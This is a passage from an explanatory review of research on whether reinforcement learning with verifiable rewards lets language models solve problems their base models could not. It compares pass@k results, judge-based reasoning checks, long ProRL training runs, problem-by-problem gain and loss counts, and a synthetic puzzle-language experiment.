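The released models differed in data, algorithm and length of training. To isolate the effect of the algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six methods: GRPO, DAPO, PPO (the older method that GRPO simplifies), and three others that, like GRPO, do without PPO's additional network. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, replaces groups of rollouts that all receive the same reward. They trained on 2,000 Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and held out 821 for testing. Each training step used 128 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, with no KL penalty.

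The researchers measured how far each algorithm fell short of the base model's coverage by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. An ideal reweighting, which made the model reliable on everything it could already solve in 256 tries, would bring this gap close to zero. They report gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points on the held-out problems, although the detailed scores in their appendix imply a slightly wider range, from 41.0 to 45.3:

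| Model | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 | Gap to base pass@256 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 | 96.4 |

All six algorithms more than doubled single-try accuracy but achieved less than half of the possible gain. DAPO did slightly better than the others on the training problems, but it needed three to six times as many samples per batch. ReMax did worst. The researchers suspect this is because it compares each response's reward with that of a single greedy response, which is built by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the greedy response's reward jumps between 0 and 1.

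These scores also weaken the claim that base models always outperform trained models at large k. At 256 samples, three of the six trained models matched or narrowly beat the base model on the held-out problems, and all six beat it on MATH500. The differences are small, since one problem changes the score by 0.12 points on the held-out set and 0.2 on MATH500. But at this stage of training, most of the algorithms showed little or no loss of coverage at 256 samples.

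### Longer training and other settings

The clear loss came when the researchers trained longer with GRPO:

| Training steps | Training-set pass@1 | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By step 450, held-out pass@256 had dropped by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the held-out ones, so much of the late improvement was specific to the training set. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to nearly 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. The run shows that prolonged training on a small set of problems reduces coverage of similar ones, but it doesn't show what would happen with a continuing supply of new problems.

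Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, as expected if larger groups more often contain a rare success, but the base model still scored higher. The researchers could run only 220 steps at this setting. Because coverage falls with longer training, the shorter run may account for part of the improvement.

A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. This is surprising, because penalizing divergence from the base model should help preserve its range of solutions, or at worst have no effect. The researchers do not explain the drop, and one pair of runs is too few to tell whether it would happen again.

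The sampling temperature may also have put the trained models at a disadvantage. Training lowers the entropy of a model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, so the trained model's samples are more alike at the same temperature. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Lower entropy therefore explains part of the loss, and later studies have looked for the remaining causes in the training process.

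In a talk about the paper, Yue and colleagues also describe a preliminary experiment with a much stronger model, Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained with RLVR alone and which was close to the best reasoning models of mid-2025. They found the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to small models and short training runs.

### Distillation

Distillation had a different effect from RLVR. Yue and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models trained from it, Oat-Zero-7B by RLVR and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RLVR is limited to what the base model already contains.

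This comparison shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to solve more problems than its base model does, so a lack of capacity does not explain the limit on RLVR models of this size. The comparison is less informative about the two training methods, because the distilled model learned from a far larger teacher, while Oat-Zero learned only from its own attempts. DeepSeek had also trained that teacher with reinforcement learning, so some of the patterns the distilled model learned may have arisen through RLVR in the larger model. A fairer test would use the same data and the same source of solutions for both methods, as a later study of supervised fine-tuning does.

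### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The main objection to these results is that pass@k in mathematics counts lucky guesses as successes. These guesses have little effect on the score at k = 1, but their effect increases with k, and the base model scores higher than the trained model when k is large.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of tries. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so for 23. On the visual problems, each model produced a valid derivation for 7 out of 8.

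AIME24 answers are easier to guess, so the researchers first asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the problems without reasoning. They discarded those it got right occasionally but in fewer than 5% of tries, which they took as a sign of guessing. This left 18 of the 30 problems. Among the hardest of these that each model solved, the base model had a valid derivation for 5 out of 6, not counting one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 out of 6. The pass@k curves on the 18 problems showed the same trend as before.

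These checks are appropriate because one valid derivation is enough to show that a model can solve a problem. They make it unlikely that the base model's successes were mostly luck. But they cover few problems and one small model, and after the check the two models differ by one problem on each of the text benchmarks. They don't show that the base model would still lead on the benchmarks where its lead was large, although guessing is an unlikely explanation for those leads because Minerva requires free-form answers and the code is checked with unit tests.

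Deciding what counts as valid is also hard. An appendix to the paper reproduces two of the base model's AIME24 responses, selected by hand from 2,048 samples, as examples of correct reasoning. One problem gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four things, along with how many own exactly two and exactly three, and asks how many own all four. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation and gets the right answer, 73, but it makes two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, and adds 437 to twice 234 to get 805. Both totals are 100 too low, and the errors cancel because the equation subtracts the second total from the first. Whether this solution counts as valid depends on how strictly a reader treats arithmetic errors when the method is right.

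### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. It counts a response as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, are correct. They compute the score with the usual pass@k estimator, but count only the responses that meet this standard instead of all those with correct answers.

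They applied it to the base model Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which its developers had trained from that base model on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Reading so many long solutions by hand was impractical, so they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. They prompted it to check each solution step by step for missing steps and errors of calculation, logic and concept, then give a verdict. The judge assessed every solution three times. They report results under three rules, which accept a solution if all three verdicts are favourable, if at least two are, or if at least one is.

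Wen and colleagues want to exclude successes like the base model's answer to an AIME24 problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The problem centres the rhombuses at the origin, but the model put the centre elsewhere and assumed that the rhombus was a square. It still reached the correct answer, 480. In another example, from an earlier version of the paper, the base model used a wrong formula for the volume of a tetrahedron, never finished the calculation and then stated the right answer, 104. That looks more like recall of a published answer than luck. The competition took place before Qwen2.5 was released, so its problems may have been in the training data.

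Measured by ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B and overtook it, as Yue's team had found. With the stricter measure the results varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Result when the reasoning must also be correct |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Trained model ahead at every k up to 1,024 |
| AIME 2025 | Trained model ahead at every k up to 1,024, by a wider margin |
| MATH500 and AMC23 | Much smaller effect, because the base model also finds sound solutions given enough tries |
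| Minerva | No improvement from training |

The AIME 2025 result is the strongest evidence, because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The researchers attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch between its physics problems and DAPO's training data. Yue's team also found the 9-point loss at 32 billion parameters on Minerva, though for a different trained model. The stricter measure does not reveal a hidden gain on this benchmark.

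### How far to trust the judge

Mistaken rejections of sound solutions widen the gap in the trained model's favour. Suppose the base model produces one sound solution to a problem in 1,024 tries and the trained model produces 300. If each solution gets three independent verdicts, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound solution, the base model would lose credit for the problem about 10% of the time under a majority vote and 49% of the time under the unanimous rule. The trained model would almost never lose credit under either rule.

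Mistaken acceptances mostly have the opposite effect, because they restore credit for flawed solutions, which the base model depends on more than the trained model does. If each verdict has a 10% chance of accepting a flawed solution, the unanimous rule accepts 0.1% of such solutions, the majority rule 2.8% and the most lenient rule 27%. If 20 of a model's thousand samples were flawed solutions that reached the right answer, there would be a 43% chance that at least one passed the majority vote.

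Wen and colleagues chose the three rules to cover both kinds of error, which works if the errors in the verdicts are independent. But all three verdicts come from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so an error in interpreting a problem will probably affect all of them. The researchers also read by hand the cases where the base model had a few correct answers and the judge had rejected the reasoning behind all of them, since a mistaken rejection would matter most there. They agreed with the judge about the critical errors it had found, which makes a large bias less likely. It would be more convincing to have mathematicians grade a sample of solutions without knowing which model had written them, since this would show how often the judge is wrong and whether it favours the trained model's style.

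They also tested the quality of the reasoning in a way that depends less on the judge. They fine-tuned separate copies of the base model on solutions that DAPO had produced at different stages of training. Solutions from later stages led to higher accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025, and those from the final model raised the base model to roughly DAPO's own single-try accuracy. Later solutions were better training material even when the judge had found errors in them, so the trained model's reasoning had improved in a way that the judge's verdicts only partly captured. But the experiment can't show that the base model would never have produced such solutions, because a model also improves when it imitates solutions it could already write but rarely did.

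The two teams' findings on AIME24 are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Yue's team discarded problems that looked guessable and found that a 7-billion-parameter base model had valid derivations for most of the hard ones it solved. Wen's team kept all the problems and found that a 32-billion-parameter base model often had none. Lucky guesses may well have inflated the base model's score on the full competition while contributing little on the 18 problems Yue's team kept. The teams' results still conflict on whether the base model keeps any lead once the guesses are gone. Yue's filtered curves suggest that it does against the SimpleRL-Zoo model, while Wen's judged curves suggest that it does not against DAPO.

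### Why rewarding answers can favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain how a reward for answers alone could improve reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model reasons correctly on a problem, α the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. With σ for the standard deviation of the reward, the average GRPO advantages are

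correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive advantage on average and flawed reasoning has a negative one. The researchers call the condition α > β the logic prior, and expect pretraining to produce it. Assuming also that each group of rollouts is large and contains both right and wrong answers, they conclude that every update makes correct reasoning more likely.

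Suppose 10% of attempts use sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which reaches it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.18, and the average advantage is about +1.87 for sound reasoning and −0.21 for flawed reasoning. Half of all right answers come from flawed reasoning, and every right answer gets the same advantage of +2.13. Training therefore discourages flawed reasoning overall, because most of it fails, but reinforces the flawed solutions that happen to succeed.

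The conclusion about every update needs stronger assumptions than these. In the simplest softmax setting, the scores of solutions that reach the right answer rise in proportion to their probability. Suppose a sound solution has probability 0.05, a flawed solution that also reaches the right answer has probability 0.80, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.15. Sound reasoning then always succeeds and flawed reasoning succeeds 84% of the time, so the condition on α and β holds. But the flawed solution's score rises 16 times as fast as the sound solution's, and the sound solution becomes less likely.

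When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning began to rise within the first 20 steps. After 400 steps, the model answered many of the training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question of this kind, the judge still found errors in the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers. Training could no longer correct these errors, because a group of sampled answers that are all correct provides no training signal.

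The theorem is also compatible with reweighting. In the numerical example, an ideal update could raise the share of sound attempts from a tenth to a half without the model learning any new solution. The theorem gives grounds to expect reasoning to improve on average, but experiments are still needed to determine whether training reaches solutions that the starting model lacked.

### Code, where no judge is needed

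The dispute over lucky guesses does not arise with programming tests, but the two teams still report different results. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on six versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained model had clearly higher pass@k on most versions. Skywork-OR1-7B, which another group trained from the same starting model, also stayed ahead at every k on the latest version. At large k its lead came entirely from medium and hard problems, and both models solved nearly all the easy ones.

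Training the same starting model on mathematics gave the opposite result. The trained model, a version of Skywork-OR1, improved pass@1 on AIME 2024 and 2025, but at large k it had no clear lead over the distilled model it started from, even when the judge also checked the reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned from distillation most of what a reward for correct answers could teach it in mathematics, but could still learn from having its code run against tests.

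Yue's team found a loss of coverage in code and Wen's team found a gain, a difference that lucky guesses can't explain. DeepCoder, AceReason and Skywork-OR1 all began from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and both teams tested on LiveCodeBench. But the models differed in size, training problems and training recipe, and the teams used different versions of the benchmark. A lead that lasts to 1,024 samples could also disappear with more samples. Up to that budget, though, at least two RLVR runs solved more programming problems than their starting model, so whether the curves cross depends on how the model was trained.

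## Evidence from long and very large training runs

Many of the training runs behind the crossing curves were short. The longest one Yue and colleagues ran themselves lasted 450 steps and used 2,000 mathematics problems. One objection is that new solutions take longer to appear, because a model may have to become reliable on easier problems before it samples its first correct answer to a hard one. NVIDIA researchers tested this idea in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), training the first version for 2,000 steps and the second for 3,000. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that pass@k kept rising over thousands of steps, and that the trained model achieved strong pass rates on tasks where the starting model had always failed.

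### How ProRL kept a long run going

ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. That model had already learned long-form reasoning from a stronger model, so comparisons with it do not show what RLVR adds to a base model.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the released model, which used about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 that tested whether the model followed instructions. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of roughly 100 kinds of computer-generated task, each with its own verifier. The model could earn partial credit on programming problems and logic puzzles.

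Long runs often stall because the model's output loses variety, which leaves more groups of rollouts with uniform rewards. To delay this, the team sampled rollouts at a high temperature of 1.2 and discarded groups whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. They also loosened the clipping limit on probability increases, so that unlikely tokens could gain more in a single update. The team kept a small KL penalty and reset its reference to the current model whenever progress stalled or validation scores fell. When the team extended the first run without a reset, performance on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on the team's 32 GPUs.

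Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on the logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning. The starting model tended to put its final answer in a box, as is usual in mathematics, but the puzzle verifier looked for special tags, so the model scored badly even on simple arithmetic. Much of the improvement on easy puzzles came from learning where to write the answer. The trained model often made no meaningful progress on several harder categories. *Scaling Up RL* attributes those failures to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggests that fixing them may require fine-tuning on additional data.

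ProRL's broad training set also makes its successes hard to interpret. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL Grokking Recipe* that when a model trains on a large mixture of tasks, it is hard to isolate why or how the model found a new strategy.

### The plateau after 3,000 steps

ProRL's scores eventually almost stopped rising. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the second version, which had used 16 rollouts per problem. Another 535 steps, taking 134 hours on 64 GPUs, raised its average mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02 and its puzzle score from 61.29 to 61.45. By then, the model had trained on far more rollouts than the models in most earlier studies. At the listed setting of 512 problems per step, 3,000 steps come to about 25 million rollouts, more than 50 times as many as in Yue's 450-step run.

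The team then raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 contains a success 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 about 40% of the time, so larger groups should let the model learn from harder problems. After 191 steps and 174 hours, the mathematics score had reached 63.03 and the puzzle score 63.09. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning. Progress did resume, which partly supports this conclusion, but both scores rose by less than two points. Some benchmarks did not improve consistently with either group size, and the team suspects that even 512 rollouts were too few for the hardest problems. The scores are averages over attempts, so they do not show whether the model solved problems it could not solve before.

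The same paper suggests why small groups might cause losses. When the sampled responses earn positive reward on balance, an update lowers the scores of all responses outside the group, including correct ones. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 counted as correct, training with small groups made some correct tokens less likely, while training with very large groups made none less likely.

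### Counting gains and losses

To find out whether long training produces new solutions, it is necessary to compare the two models problem by problem. Wu and colleagues, whose team includes four contributors to ProRL, did this on 13 benchmarks. They gave the starting and trained models the same number of tries and put each problem into one of four categories:

- **Kept:** both models solved it at least once.
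- **Gained:** only the trained model solved it.
- **Lost:** only the starting model solved it.
- **Never solved:** neither model solved it.

The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models had 8,192 tries at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each problem in programming, science, logic, language and factual knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter models had half as many tries and were not tested on either version of one programming benchmark. The last two columns below, calculated from the problem counts, show gains as a share of the problems the starting model failed and losses as a share of those it solved.

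| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved | Gain rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
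| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 and gained 48, a split far too uneven to be chance. The 14-billion-parameter AceReason model lost 23 and gained 8. A split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time if the two models were equally able. The Phi model lost 23 and gained 16, which could easily be chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

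ProRL's second version, trained for more steps and with a changed recipe, gained 12 more problems than the first but also lost 12 more, so the net result was the same. Of its 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, even though mathematics made up nearly half of the test problems.

The raw counts show that coverage shrank, but they exaggerate how much more readily training destroys solutions than creates them. ProRL's starting model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 problems, so there were three times as many problems to lose as to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained and lost problems at similar rates, solving 5.7% of the previously unsolved problems and losing 6.8% of the solved ones. All four larger models gained a greater share of the unsolved problems than they lost of the solved ones. Comparing rates isn't fair either, because the unsolved problems are harder and some may be beyond any model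 of that size. Still, a benchmark on which the starting model scores 96% leaves little room to show new abilities. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) instead uses only problems that the starting model failed to solve within a realistic sampling budget. This leaves plenty of room for gains but cannot detect losses, and it may count a few false gains because the starting model will have failed some problems through bad luck.

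### Are the losses only lost guesses?

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem with this many samples, since 8,192 random guesses have a 99.97% chance of including the correct answer to an AIME problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises the same objection to pass@k as Wen and colleagues, but proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of the model's responses are correct. That removes most guesses, but it would also discard sound solutions that a model finds once in a thousand tries, and the dispute is largely about these solutions.

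Lucky guessing has little effect on the programming results. ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 16 problems and lost 37 across the three programming sets, so lucky guessing cannot explain all the losses.

The same benchmarks help resolve a conflict between results from the shorter studies. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B stayed ahead of their shared starting model on versions of LiveCodeBench when given up to 1,024 samples per problem. With 2,048 samples, Wu and colleagues found almost no difference. On version 5, the starting model solved 62.8% of the problems, AceReason 62.5% and Skywork 62.2%. On version 6, the figures were 64.1%, 63.4% and 62.6%. The two teams' settings may differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with a lead that disappears as the number of samples grows.

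Wu and colleagues also checked whether gains and losses corresponded to changes in the probability of good reasoning. They measured the perplexity of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 under both ProRL and its starting model. On the AIME 2024 problems that ProRL had lost, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12, so training had made this reasoning less likely. On the Olympiad problems that ProRL had gained, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. These results suggest that the gains and losses were not just accidents of sampling. However, the gained set contained only a handful of problems, and the test covers only two styles of solution, so a model could assign less probability to both and still solve the problem in another way.

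### Three puzzles with three outcomes

ProRL's strongest claims concern Reasoning Gym, which the counts above exclude. Wu and colleagues tested the first version of the ProRL model on tasks that its developers had described as hard for the starting model. They first clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats, such as fractions written in typesetting code, which removed much of the formatting problem. Of the 15 tasks whose full curves they report, both models eventually reached 100% on nine, the trained model kept a lead on three, and the starting model overtook it on three. One task of each kind appears below.

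| Task | Samples per problem | Starting model | ProRL-1.5B-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| | 32 | 80% | 100% |
| | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| | 1,024 | 25% | 37% |
| | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| | 128 | 30% | 30% |
| | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In graph colouring, the model must give each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. Training made the model eight times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the starting model could already solve every problem given enough attempts. This is what we would expect if training only reweights answers the starting model could already produce. The practical benefit is still large, since one attempt from the trained model does nearly as well as a thousand from the starting model.

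The best evidence for expansion is boxnet, a task in which the model plans how robot arms should move boxes to their targets. The trained model still led the starting model by about 15 percentage points after 16,384 samples per problem. If the starting model fails a problem that many times, its success probability is almost certainly below one in 5,000. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The starting model may be able to perform the individual operations but rarely combine them all correctly in one response, and training may have made the combination reliable. Or training may have taught the model the strict format that boxnet requires for plans. The researchers repaired many formatting errors before scoring, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

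In the leg-counting task, models add up the legs in a list of animals. ProRL's score stayed at 30% from 2 samples to 1,024. The starting model's answers varied more, and it overtook ProRL beyond 128 samples. Some of these late successes may have been lucky guesses, because they were rare and each answer is a whole number. A third task in this group, evaluating powers of numbers, gives firmer evidence of a loss. The starting model solved every problem within 32 samples, while ProRL remained at 90% after 1,024.

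### How the sampling budget decides what is new

In a fourth puzzle, graph colouring with 20 points, the label "new" depends heavily on the number of samples. With one sample per problem, the starting model solved nothing, while ProRL solved 88%. With eight samples, ProRL solved every problem, so with eight or more, any problem the starting model failed would count as a gain.

| Samples per problem | Starting model | Share that counts as newly solved |
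|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 98% |
| 64 | 19% | 81% |
| 1,024 | 41% | 59% |
| 2,048 | 76% | 24% |
| 4,096 | 90% | 10% |

A researcher who stopped at 64 samples would conclude that training had taught the model to solve most of these puzzles, but with 4,096 samples would conclude that it had mostly made an existing ability reliable. The overall trend is clear, though the exact figures at the high end are uncertain. Doubling the number of independent samples could raise an average of 41% to about 65% at most, so the jump to 76% suggests sampling noise or a difference in how the researchers drew the larger batches.

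NVIDIA's claim about tasks on which the starting model "always failed" is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems

Coverage could shrink because any further training on mathematics narrows a model. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by supervised fine-tuning and another with DAPO, using the same set of about 103,000 problems. They sampled each model 256 times per problem.

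| Benchmark | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After DAPO | Gained / lost, fine-tuning | Gained / lost, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 5 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| AMC23 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
| Olympiad | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |

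Across these five benchmarks, fine-tuning gained 97 problems and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On a sixth, AIME 2024, fine-tuning gained four and lost four, and DAPO finished one problem ahead of the starting model. With a single try, DAPO matched or beat fine-tuning on all five benchmarks with published single-try scores. For example, DAPO scored 85.0% on MATH500 and 40.8% on Minerva, compared with 78.2% and 36.0% for fine-tuning.

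The comparison rules out two explanations for DAPO's losses: that the model had no room to learn more solutions, and that the problems were unsuitable for teaching them. It is weaker evidence that imitation is inherently better than reward at expanding coverage, because fine-tuning needs worked solutions and Wu and colleagues do not say who or what wrote theirs. If a stronger model did, the fine-tuned model received information that the DAPO-trained model never had, as in Yue's earlier comparison between RLVR and distillation. A better control would fine-tune the model on its own correct solutions, so that the two methods differed only in how they used those solutions.

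A model trained with DAPO solved 25 Olympiad problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. But after 256 failures, a success probability of up to 1.2% per attempt remains plausible, so the starting model might have solved many of these problems with a few hundred more tries.

### A run with a trillion parameters

ProRL trained a small model for a long time. A larger base model might behave differently, because it has more knowledge and its first attempts are more varied. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active at a time, without using human-written solutions.

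In the first stage, the model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format. After 3,600 steps, it scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 in single attempts. A smaller model from the same family, with 104 billion parameters, reached only 71.7% after 5,200 steps of the same training. The smaller base model scored 86.2% when the team instead fine-tuned it on solutions from the larger trained model, so it could evidently learn much more than it had discovered through its own attempts.

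Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1,024 early in training to see whether the model was solving new problems. Pass@1,024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept increasing. They interpret this as a discovery phase, in which training brings more problems within reach, followed by a sharpening phase, in which the model becomes more reliable on those problems. If they are right, the two sides of the dispute may partly be describing different stages of the same process.

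The evidence for the discovery phase is thin, however. The paper describes the curve but doesn't give its values, the benchmark or the base model's score, so a reader cannot tell how many problems the run gained over its starting point. It also doesn't compare individual problems, so a flat curve could hide equal numbers of gains and losses. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, and training taught it to do so, to use the expected format and to write longer responses. These changes could cause an early rise by making existing knowledge usable, without adding new methods. Measuring the base model's pass@1,024 with a few worked examples in its prompt, so that it wrote in the right form, would help show whether this explanation is correct.

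Tang and colleagues' explanation of "discovery" is more modest than the name, since they describe the new reasoning patterns as having lain dormant since pretraining and call the base model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning cannot exceed. Their experiment does not establish this bound. To test it, they would have to remove a mathematical technique from the pretraining data and see whether reinforcement learning could recover it. The plateau in pass@1,024 could reflect a limit set by pretraining, but it could also have occurred because the problems were too easy or because groups of 16 rollouts were too small to find rarer solutions.

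### What new proofs by AI systems show

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. They could not have copied these proofs from their training data, because nobody had found them before. The proofs show that whole systems can produce new solutions, but they don't show whether RLVR gives a model abilities that its base model lacked.

The reweighting view is compatible with original proofs, because a base model already assigns some probability to proofs that nobody has written. The base model might produce such a proof if sampled enough times.

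Other parts of the system could also explain the result. Pretraining supplies the mathematical knowledge. Search lets a system make many attempts and keep one that passes a proof checker. Scaffolding, the software around the model, can divide a problem into lemmas, store partial results and run several copies of the model at once. If a model finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts on average, a system that makes 30,000 attempts and checks them all has a 95% chance of finding it, whether or not RLVR raised the model's success rate.

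To separate these contributions, a developer would have to run the base and trained models in the same scaffolding, with the same tools and amount of computing power, and publish the results for each problem. Formal proofs suit this comparison because a proof checker rules out nearly all lucky guesses. The main difficulty is that a base model may be unable to use the tools or follow the scaffolding's instructions. It could then fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics, much as ProRL's starting model failed puzzles by putting its answers in the wrong place. A little fine-tuning of both models on tool use would make the comparison fairer.

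Whether a developer has published such a comparison matters more to this dispute than how impressive the proofs are. *Ring-Zero* does not provide one, since it compares its model with leading commercial systems only on single-try accuracy. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) comes closer by reporting how many tasks improved and worsened after reinforcement learning. On a 600-task test of office automation, 99 tasks improved, 23 worsened and 478 stayed the same. But these counts compare average success rates, and the figures are what one attempt per task would produce. The starting model might therefore have solved a task counted as improved if it had been given a second try. Similarly, how much RLVR contributed to a new proof remains unknown unless the base model has had the same chance to find it.

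## Experiments on tasks the starting model never solved

Training a model on one narrow kind of task that it always fails at first is a cleaner test of whether RLVR adds new abilities than training it on a broad mixture of problems, as ProRL did. Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a set of synthetic programming problems, for this purpose in 2025. In its main experiment, a model that had failed all 128 attempts at each problem learned to solve nearly every problem, although ordinary RLVR alone was not enough to achieve this.

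### A new puzzle language

The task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols, and the factory has two kinds of machine. A puller removes the symbol at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that symbol's colour. A painter adds a symbol to the end of the tape. The factory accepts a robot by routing it to the exit.

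The original game was visual, so Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing factories and explained its rules in the prompt. They argue that the pretraining data cannot have contained solutions, because the language and puzzles are new and players' solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites. This makes it very unlikely that the model could copy a finished program. The underlying idea is more familiar, because many of these factories are finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science. Such a machine reads symbols one at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed set of states it is in.

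The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red. It used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had 4 billion parameters and was already tuned to follow instructions. It solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts.

### From partial credit to a sudden jump

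Sun and colleagues first tried ordinary GRPO with 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle. A factory earned a reward only if it passed every test. Training stalled because GRPO can't learn from a group in which every rollout fails. Practitioners run into the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a task far beyond the base model in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

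The team then rewarded each factory for the share of tests it passed. The score rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one factory in 10,000 passing all its tests. On this task, a factory can earn partial credit without being close to a full solution. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is the right answer.

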